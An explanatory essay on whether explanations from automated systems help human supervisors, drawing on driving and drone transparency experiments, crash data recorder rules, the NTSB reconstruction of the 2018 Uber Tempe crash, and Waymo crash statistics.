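*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a self-driving car drives well but gives wrong explanations. In the study, 232 people in the United States, with an average age under 24, watched short videos of a simulated car. Each person saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog, in three versions with identical driving. In one version, the car correctly announced what it was doing and why. In another, it gave the wrong reason, for example a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, it also misreported its action, for example announcing a merge to the right while slowing down.

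| Average rating (0 to 10, except the second row) | Action and reason right | Reason wrong | Action and reason wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort with relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the versions was statistically significant. The drop in the last row surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed. But the viewers may have been reasonable, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might also misjudge where that person will go next. Whether they were right would depend on whether the car's stated reasons influence its driving. Stated reasons do influence driving in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, but they hardly do in ORION.

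Confidence in the car's driving fell by a further 0.45 points when the action it wrongly announced would have caused a crash. People were less willing to rely on the car when they saw more risk of harm, but more willing when they thought the driving was difficult.

The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it cannot show whether an accurate explanation is better than none. Participants saw each situation three times, which probably made the mistakes easier to spot than they would be on a real journey. They also needed no expertise to spot them, since anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts often failed to notice errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. A forklift driver who reads "person detection normal" is in much the same position, because the driver cannot check the message from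 the cab.

Older driving studies compared different kinds of accurate explanation. According to Kaufman and colleagues, Koo and others found in 2015 that safety improved most clearly when a car told its driver both what it was doing and why, although drivers preferred to hear only why. This is a good reason not to choose a design by asking people which one they prefer.

The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), every participant preferred to get an explanation before a manoeuvre. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work on explanations and trust in automated cars. In that work, trust rose when people learned beforehand what the car would do and why, but did not rise significantly when they learned only the reason, and only afterwards. The explanations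 differed in both timing and content, so it is unclear which mattered. Du and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which the car explained itself after asking the driver to take over. The drivers felt that they understood the request better, but their trust did not increase significantly, which may well be appropriate when a car has just given up control.

More information can also improve one outcome while worsening another. *Information vs situation* describes a virtual-reality study in which a complete picture of the car's surroundings took more mental effort to follow but made the ride less stressful.

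### Three levels of transparency

A passenger can often ignore an explanation, but an operator has to use it to decide whether to accept a proposal, reject it or step in. Many experiments with operators follow the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) explains that the model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The model sorts the information on a display into three levels. The middle column below comes from an experiment with a robot that accompanies soldiers, and the last column describes a hypothetical self-driving forklift under supervision.

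| Level | Robot in a squad of soldiers | Self-driving forklift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. What the system is doing and intends to do | Its current resources | "Taking a pallet to bay 4" |
| 2. Why | What it gives priority to while following the squad | "Slowing because boxes hide part of the aisle" |
| 3. What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | How its choices will affect its resources, with the uncertainty | "Arriving in 40 seconds, but may miss people in this light" |

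The levels are usually cumulative, so a display at level 3 also shows the first two. Level 3 is the most unusual, because explanations of AI tend to focus on reasons. It would also have helped most in the dim aisle, if the truck's makers had discovered the weakness.

Experimenters interpret the levels differently, which makes their results hard to combine. Some compare level 1 alone with all three levels together, so they cannot tell whether the reasons or the predictions produced an improvement.

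### What the reviews found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,714 search results and kept 17 experiments. About half concerned military systems, such as drones and robots that support ground troops. The results depended on the operator's job. People who had to respond to a system's proposals generally judged them better when they could see more of its workings, with no increase in workload. People who supervised a system and could step in also tended to do better, though with exceptions. For people who only watched, there was no clear pattern. Across all 17 experiments, only two found that transparency increased workload.

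The results on speed were mixed but mostly favourable. In some of the drone experiments, operators started evasive manoeuvres sooner when they had more information, but in another they took longer to respond to proposals. The two experiments with cars did not require anyone to intervene, so they provide no evidence on how quickly a driver takes over.

Twelve of the experiments used students or other laypeople. Van de Merwe and colleagues counted the participants as experts in only four, two of which used car drivers.

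One of the other two was a set of three nuclear studies, probably the most realistic evidence in the review. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, put licensed crews in a full simulator of a power plant. In the first two studies, the displays showed what small automatic devices, such as controllers and safety interlocks, were doing to individual parts of the plant. This helped the crews respond faster and notice more problems. In the third, a single program ran the procedures for the whole plant and had its own screens showing its past and current activities. The benefits disappeared, and van de Merwe and colleagues report that the crews even detected fewer deviations in the plant. They suggest this was because the crews had to watch the plant and the program at the same time, and the separate screens drew their attention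 away from the plant.

That result matters for newer systems, because an AI that runs a whole operation is more like the program in the third study than a controller on a single valve. The result also suggests that an explanation's placement can matter as much as its content. For example, a driver reading a message on a tablet beside the forklift's steering wheel could miss the person the message was meant to point out.

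Meta-analyses have reached different conclusions about whether transparency improves performance. Pharmer and colleagues report that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and others found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, along with greater dependence on the automation. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The two findings may be compatible, because when individual studies contradict each other, their average has a wide margin of error, which can include both zero and a useful improvement. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment with 24 people and found no evidence that giving a rationale for machine maintenance advice improved how they relied on the advice, though an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect.

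### More good advice accepted, and more bad advice

An overall score can combine two effects that matter very differently for safety. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, given each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. A program recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the program gave to each criterion. The fuller display also showed the program's calculations, so an attentive student could see, for example, that they did not account for rain on the route.

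In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised the share of correct recommendations they accepted from 88% to 92%, a small to medium effect by the usual convention (0.43 standard deviations). The display did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong recommendations. They also became more inclined to agree with the program whether or not it was right.

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. If H is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

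d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. A lower c means they are more inclined to say yes. In the experiment, d′ did not change significantly, but c fell from −0.30 to −0.48.

Working backwards from these averages gives only a rough estimate of F, about 28% with the basic display and 33% with the fuller one. Even so, it shows what is at stake. Out of 100 missions, the program would give 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones:

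| Display | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Right choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 9.6 | 5.6 | 84.8 |
| Fuller | 6.4 | 6.6 | 87.0 |

The fuller display produces about two more right choices and one more accepted mistake. It is worth having if accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful. If accepting bad advice is more than about three times as harmful, the display does more harm than good. On the forklift, rejecting good advice might mean an unnecessary stop, while accepting bad advice might mean hitting somebody.

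The estimate of F is also uncertain because each student saw only about ten wrong recommendations per display, so a single choice moved that student's rate by about ten percentage points. But the pattern also appeared when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments. With fuller displays, participants accepted good advice more often, worked faster, had a lower workload and trusted the system more. They were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the system.

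Agreeing with a system more often is sometimes the right response. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier ship navigation experiment in which students relied too little on a collision-avoidance aid. The students followed it 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. Their ship passed the other one at more than twice the distance when they followed the aid as when they didn't. Pharmer and colleagues then gave 72 students a version that also took account of the rules for ships at sea, and told them so in advance. Compliance and safety both improved. However, both the aid and the instructions had changed, so the improvement might have come from better advice instead of the explanation.

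### Getting people to check

If people start out too sceptical of a good system, almost any explanation that makes them agree with it more often will help. Getting people to catch a system's mistakes is harder, and several plausible ways of doing so have failed.

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from showing how confident the system was. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with drones, also found no benefit from confidence ratings, although revealing the program's reasoning did improve accuracy. Confidence ratings probably didn't help because "80% confident" gives an operator nothing to compare with the map. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback designed to correct people's trust did not make their use of the advice more accurate either.

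Another idea was to let people ask for details. Tatasciore and colleagues expected students to study the fuller display more carefully if they had chosen it. The students chose it on only about 41% of missions, mainly the ones that seemed difficult, and their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Telling them that a mistake would cost more of their bonus did not make them choose it more often. Letting operators ask for details also relies on them recognizing which cases are difficult.

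Withholding the recommendation had a small effect. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task with and without recommendations. Students who had extra information correctly judged its accuracy 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. This suggests they checked slightly more closely without a recommendation, but they also chose the right vehicle less often, in 85% of missions rather than 89%. If a system is usually right, removing its advice to prevent over-reliance would do more harm than good.

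The same experiment shows that more detail need not slow people down. One group saw only the final scores for each vehicle, while another also saw, in simple symbols, how the program had calculated them. The second group took an average of 15.7 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 19.9 for the first, and reported a lower workload. Checking the calculation was probably faster than reconstructing it.

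The most promising result comes from *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), in which people worked with an AI that planned routes. One design involved them in the observation stage, where they worked with information about the surroundings before relying on the plan. This took more effort, but they were less prone to over-reliance, and the team did better when the AI was unreliable. Letting people adjust the finished plan worked less well. When the AI was fully reliable, this option increased workload and left them with a poorer shared picture of the situation.

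People seem most likely to catch a system's mistakes when they have evidence besides its conclusion and look at that evidence before accepting the conclusion. The fuller drone display gave the students such evidence but did not make them look at it first, which may be why they often overlooked errors that were visible on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which transparency did not make up for the effects of time pressure or a second task.

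### A few hours in a simulator

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and the sessions were short. Each person in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues watched 27 clips of 10 to 30 seconds, or at most 13.5 minutes of driving. The ship experiment took place online and lasted about 45 minutes. The drone experiments lasted two and a half hours, including training. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study of people sharing control with an automated car, the session lasted 90 minutes, but the experimental trials took only about 14 of them.

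Short sessions may make explanations look less useful than they are. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, with 88 students, the fuller display made no difference in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, students with that display were clearly better at telling good advice from bad than students with the basic one, apparently because they had needed practice to read it.

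But short sessions can also hide over-reliance, because an afternoon's experiment cannot reproduce the effect of driving for months with a brake that works. A driver who has seen a warning 2,000 times may not notice it, even if students read it carefully on the first day.

### Rules that count on a supervisor

Many safety arguments and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, rely on a person to oversee the machine. According to *Human-controllable AI*, such control is meaningful only if the person understands how the system makes its decisions and can intervene effectively. Explanations can contribute to that understanding, but the experiments give little reason to assume that a supervisor with an explanation will catch the system's mistakes.

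Real supervision is also harder than the experiments because mistakes can be rarer and feedback less certain. The program that advised the students was wrong on one mission in five, and they learned after each mission whether it had been right. If a remote supervisor approves 200 decisions per shift from a system that errs once in 1,000, the supervisor will face a mistake about once every five shifts, and might not be told about it afterwards. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe this as the automation conundrum, in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively as the system becomes more reliable.

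A regulator could therefore ask for evidence that supervisors catch failures, rather than evidence that they have an explanation or say they trust it. The warehouse could run drills in which a dummy appears from behind the boxes while the automatic brake is secretly off, some with the new warning display and some without. If drivers stopped in time in 70% of the drills, they would be a real but unreliable safeguard. The drills would have to be rare and unannounced, because drivers who expect a dummy will watch for it.

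Some decisions leave no time for supervision. The students had 24 to 60 seconds to consider each recommendation and the ship navigators had 8, but the forklift reaches the colleague in 1.3 seconds. An explanation can therefore help only beforehand, by persuading the driver to take another aisle, or afterwards, by getting the lamp repaired. During those 1.3 seconds, safety has to come from the brake, the speed limit and the driver's own view of the aisle.

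Even when there is time to check, checking takes effort, and employers may try to save labor by giving each supervisor more machines to watch. The aviators in the USAARL report complied more as their workload rose. A display that makes a supervisor of two trucks more careful could therefore make a supervisor of twenty less careful, unless the rule that requires a supervisor also limits how many trucks each one watches.

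## What must be recorded so that an accident can be explained?

The forklift reaches the colleague in 1.3 seconds, so any full explanation of what went wrong has to come later, from records. Long before the accident, somebody decides what the machine records, what triggers the recording, and how soon the machine may overwrite the data. Those decisions limit what an investigator can find out.

### What recorders keep

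An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which continuously stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls, and a separate cockpit voice recorder. The data recorder generally keeps at least the last 25 hours, so it also covers the hours before a crash in which a fault was developing. Winfield and colleagues consider an equivalent recorder essential for autonomous systems.

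A car's event data recorder stores much less. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets minimum requirements for recorders in cars and light vans. The recorder holds recent measurements in a temporary memory that it keeps overwriting. It saves them only if the car's lengthways or sideways speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, an air bag or similar restraint fires, or an external device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

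A change in speed of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is a deceleration of about 15 m/s², or 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary brakes cannot slow a car that quickly, so even a hard emergency stop leaves no record if the car hits nothing.

The regulation sets no retention period in days. The memory must hold at least three events. A new event may overwrite an old one unless the recorder has locked it, as it does, for example, after an air bag fires. The required data exclude sound, video, location, date, time and information about the driver, so an investigator needs other ways to match a record to a crash. One clue is the number of times the car had been switched on, which the recorder stores at the crash and again when somebody downloads the data.

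Cars that drive themselves need a second device, which UN rules call a data storage system for automated driving. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) describes the task of the UN group responsible for both devices, which should record enough to "establish the cause of any crash" and the status of the system and the driver. But the rules for automated lane keeping, *UN Regulation No. 157* (UNECE, 2023), define the storage system more narrowly, as a means of determining the interactions between the automated system and the driver. It stores events such as the automated system's activation or its demand that the driver take over. These records can show whether the driver or the automated system was driving, but not why a car that was driving itself failed to brake. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working party agreed in 2022 that such data could also help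 to settle liability, although this was not their main purpose.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require more. UN News (2026) reported in June that vehicles must store safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight. UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs recommends recording time-stamped events, such as when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, plus continuous data on its movements and sensors around a collision. A correction described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) makes images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it.

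This regulation is not yet in force. According to an official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group has already listed the storage system among the items to amend or improve. The retention period may also depend on the manufacturer. For lane-keeping systems in Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency asks for details of this period and of how to download the data, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

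In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like a flight recorder, it would run continuously, storing sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. The internal state is harder to record. Winfield and colleagues point out that recording the reasons for decisions requires access to processes inside the control system that its programming interface would not normally expose. IEEE 7001 requires a record of these reasons only at investigators' level 4.

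### Tempe, second by second

A test car that Uber was operating in 2018 recorded far more than any of these car rules require. On the night of 18 March, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

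The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians and measured their movement. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

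| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
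| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

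The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 65 metres. But the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, both of which would have kept her out of the car's path.

The software lost her earlier positions when its label for her changed. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, it still predicted the wrong path, because it projected the path of a vehicle or bicycle along the lane. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's positions when the label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

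### The second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

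If the danger remained after one second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the impact less severe, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead.

The logged speeds allow a rough check of what this cost. At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The distance it needed to stop at Uber's limit was:

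19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m

So the car could not have stopped in time within that limit. But the police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of just under 21 metres. That is too close to the distance available to show that full braking would have saved her, particularly as brakes take time to reach full force. Still, an investigator who read only that braking could not prevent the collision might have mistaken a limit in Uber's software for a physical limit of the car.

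Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But if the deceleration had increased at no more than 5 m/s³, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on that rate to 20 m/s³ and removed the one-second delay.

### The operator and the company

The log alone was not enough to explain the crash. To understand an entry such as "other, stationary", a reader had to know that the software gave such objects no goal and dropped their history. The log also could not show why the Volvo's own emergency brake did nothing. Uber had designed its system to switch that brake off during automated driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

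Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency brake working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, since Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

A camera facing inwards showed that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact, the final time from 6 seconds until about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. Records from outside the car showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

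Uber's practices made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one. Managers could check the inward-facing videos but rarely did, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber also trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but its software could not assign that goal to pedestrians. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

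The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The records help to identify these causes, but someone else could use the same records to rank them differently. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and the car's original emergency brake might have done the same if it had been switched on. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

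### What a smaller recorder would have missed

A basic event data recorder might have stored nothing about this crash. The car was so much heavier than the woman and her bicycle that 0.7 seconds after the impact it was still travelling at 37 mph, and its air bags did not deploy. A collision like this could kill somebody without meeting any of the triggers in Regulation 160, unless the car has an external device such as a pop-up bonnet.

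The planned 14 seconds of images would cover the whole period when the labels kept changing, if the car registered the collision. But they would not show the operator's habit of looking down, which took 39 minutes of video to establish, or Uber's lack of checks, which had lasted for months. Investigators who have a record of only the last few seconds will tend to find the causes of the accident there, in the software or in the operator's final glance.

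Near misses need a different trigger for recording. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission proposal from November 2025 for a trigger based on time to collision. If the car calculates that time from the objects it has detected, the trigger depends on the detector, which may be the part that failed. Hard braking by the driver could start a recording without relying on the detector, just as it could prompt an explanation from the forklift.

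### If one network had been driving

The NTSB could follow the failure step by step because Uber had divided the driving into parts with readable outputs. If one end-to-end network had instead turned the sensor data directly into a planned path, the log could still show the images, the car's speed, the planned path at each moment and the braking. The videos of the operator, the tablet's log and the company's records would be just as useful. But the car's log might have no label that switched from "vehicle" to "other", and no predicted path for the woman.

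An investigator could see that the network kept planning to drive straight on, but not whether it had failed to detect her or had detected her and predicted that she would stop. A manufacturer could add a display of detected objects or have the model output reasons for its plan. But the tests of driving models showed that the planned path may depend very little on those reasons.

Uber's system had a similar but smaller gap. The NTSB showed how the changing labels affected the predicted path, but it did not trace the changes to particular features of the sensor data. It attributed the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. This does not explain why the software assigned the label "bicycle" at one moment and "other" at the next.

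Repairs would also differ. Uber could replace the rule that discarded an object's history, since its engineers knew where to find that rule. The maker of an end-to-end network would probably have to retrain it on more scenes of people pushing bicycles, and then check that the retraining had not made it worse at something else.

### Running the decision again

Investigators can experiment on the network if they have the exact version that was driving the car. They could remove the bicycle from the recorded images, or add a crosswalk, and see whether the planned path changes. The NTSB recorded the software version in the Uber car, and Regulation 157 defines an identification number for the relevant software. But a version number is useful for these experiments only if somebody has kept the corresponding model, including its weights.

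Investigators also need the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with any information it kept from earlier inputs. A tracker that receives one image without the previous ten may give a different output. If the model makes random choices, the recorder should store the seed, the starting number that determines them. Before changing anything, investigators should run the original model on the original inputs. If it does not reproduce the logged output, or come very close to it, something is missing and further experiments may be misleading.

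Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This suggests that the later software would have handled the scene, but it does not show which of Uber's changes made the difference. To find out, an engineer could run the simulation twice with the software from the night of the crash, once with only the tracking history restored and once with only the braking delay removed.

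Recorded images have another limit. If the altered software brakes 4 seconds before the impact, the images recorded 3 seconds before it no longer match, because they come from a car that did not brake. From then on, investigators need a simulator, and their result depends on how realistic it is. The forklift's case is easier at first, because investigators need only the recorded image and a believable brighter version of it to test whether the detector would have given the colleague a score above 0.5 with the lamp on.

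### Storage, privacy and tampering

Keeping every input takes a lot of storage. Eleven cameras that each produce ten uncompressed high-definition images a second generate about 680 megabytes a second, which is nearly 10 gigabytes for a 14-second window and about 20 terabytes for an eight-hour shift. Lossy compression greatly reduces this but slightly alters the pixels, so a detector score of 0.49 on the original images might become 0.51 when investigators rerun the detector on the compressed ones.

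A recorder could keep exact inputs around a trigger and less detailed data, such as labels, scores and planned paths, the rest of the time. The less detailed data takes up little space. Recording a hundred objects ten times a second, at 50 bytes each, would produce about 1.4 gigabytes per eight-hour shift. An engineer could then search the log for other low scores in the same aisle even after the recorder had overwritten the images.

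Images also capture people who never agreed to appear in them. Regulation 160 avoids much of this problem by leaving out video and location. The newer rules protect privacy less but provide better evidence. In the Tempe case, video of the operator showed how often and for how long she looked away from the road, which suggests that the most intrusive recordings can also be among the most useful. One compromise is to encrypt such video and overwrite it after a set period unless a serious event occurs.

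Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the record. After the Tempe crash, Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor information. The NTSB compared the car's movements in Uber's data with those in Volvo's modules and found that they matched. But Volvo's modules held no copy of the labels or predicted paths, so the comparison could not confirm that part of Uber's data.

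*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, lists protection against tampering among the requirements for storage systems. One method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody later changes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. An outside body should hold copies of some codes, because a company that controlled the whole log could recalculate them. Even then, the codes cannot show that the software recorded everything it should have.

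### A replay is not the cause

An accurate recording can still give the wrong impression. The video from the Uber car's forward-facing cameras made the road look much darker than it was. The woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, so a viewer might conclude that no driver could have stopped in time. Four days later, the police returned at the same hour with the same car, and an officer in similar clothing stood in the road with a bicycle. The officer at the wheel, driving at 5 mph, could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) before the impact site.

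The car's records also could not show what the woman was thinking. The NTSB could not establish whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake for her.

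## Is proof of safety enough, or must the system also be explained?

The NTSB took 20 months to explain the Tempe crash. A regulator deciding whether a whole fleet may operate has to judge the risk of future crashes, and might ask only for evidence that the machines rarely hurt anyone. If forklifts with an automatic brake injured far fewer people than forklifts without one, it might seem unnecessary to know how the detector tells a person from a stack of boxes.

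### The case for testing alone

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that careful testing can justify relying on a system nobody can explain. He also thinks theories about causes are often a poor guide in medicine, because many are incomplete or wrong.

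A plausible theory can mislead doctors badly, and a trial of heart drugs exposed one such mistake by counting deaths. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The drugs did suppress the beats, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

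Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar case against explanations of individual AI decisions in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map may highlight the part of a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia, but it does not show which features of that area the model responded to. Doctors may assume the model responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation, including on external data, and warn against requiring explainability before a model can be used in the clinic.

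A later experiment partly supports them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps that should have exposed the bias reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that may be due to chance. With a good model, accuracy rose slightly whether or not the clinicians saw heat maps. So the explanations did no measurable harm, but they did not provide the protection that people usually want from them.

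Both papers are mainly about a clinician with one patient. They are less relevant to an engineer who uses explanations to search for faults across thousands of cases, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

Waiting for explanations could also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled the introduction of driverless cars in the United States. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. By this reasoning, requiring explanations would harm road users if it kept safer cars off the road.

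### Waymo's record

The strongest crash data for this argument come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. For serious crashes, the company's figure is a 95% reduction, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

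Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who include Waymo's own researchers, describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They take Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, they use police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, with more weight on the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

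Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers also raise the human rate. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The correction accounts for only a small part of the gap, though critics are likely to question it because it makes human drivers look worse. Suppose the corrected human rate is 100 and Waymo's is 18, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be 68, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

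Another objection is that the average human driver may be drunk, or may have an old car without modern safety equipment. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, addresses the second point. It compares insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against people driving recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. The study does not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, who would be harder to beat. Waymo's staff also helped to write both papers, so an independent analysis would be useful.

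Koopman and Widen (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that the definition of safety for these vehicles must include legal and ethical constraints as well as total harm. A fleet could reduce injuries overall and still be unacceptable if it shifted danger from passengers to pedestrians or drove recklessly in one kind of situation.

### What 270 million miles leave open

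Injury crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than r, this probability has to be at most 5%, so:

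n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

"Driving to Safety" uses a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which means a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Waymo has driven about that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Counting that crash, as Waymo does under its own method, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Excluding it because the Waymo was stationary is also reasonable, but then someone has to judge fault in every human crash as well.

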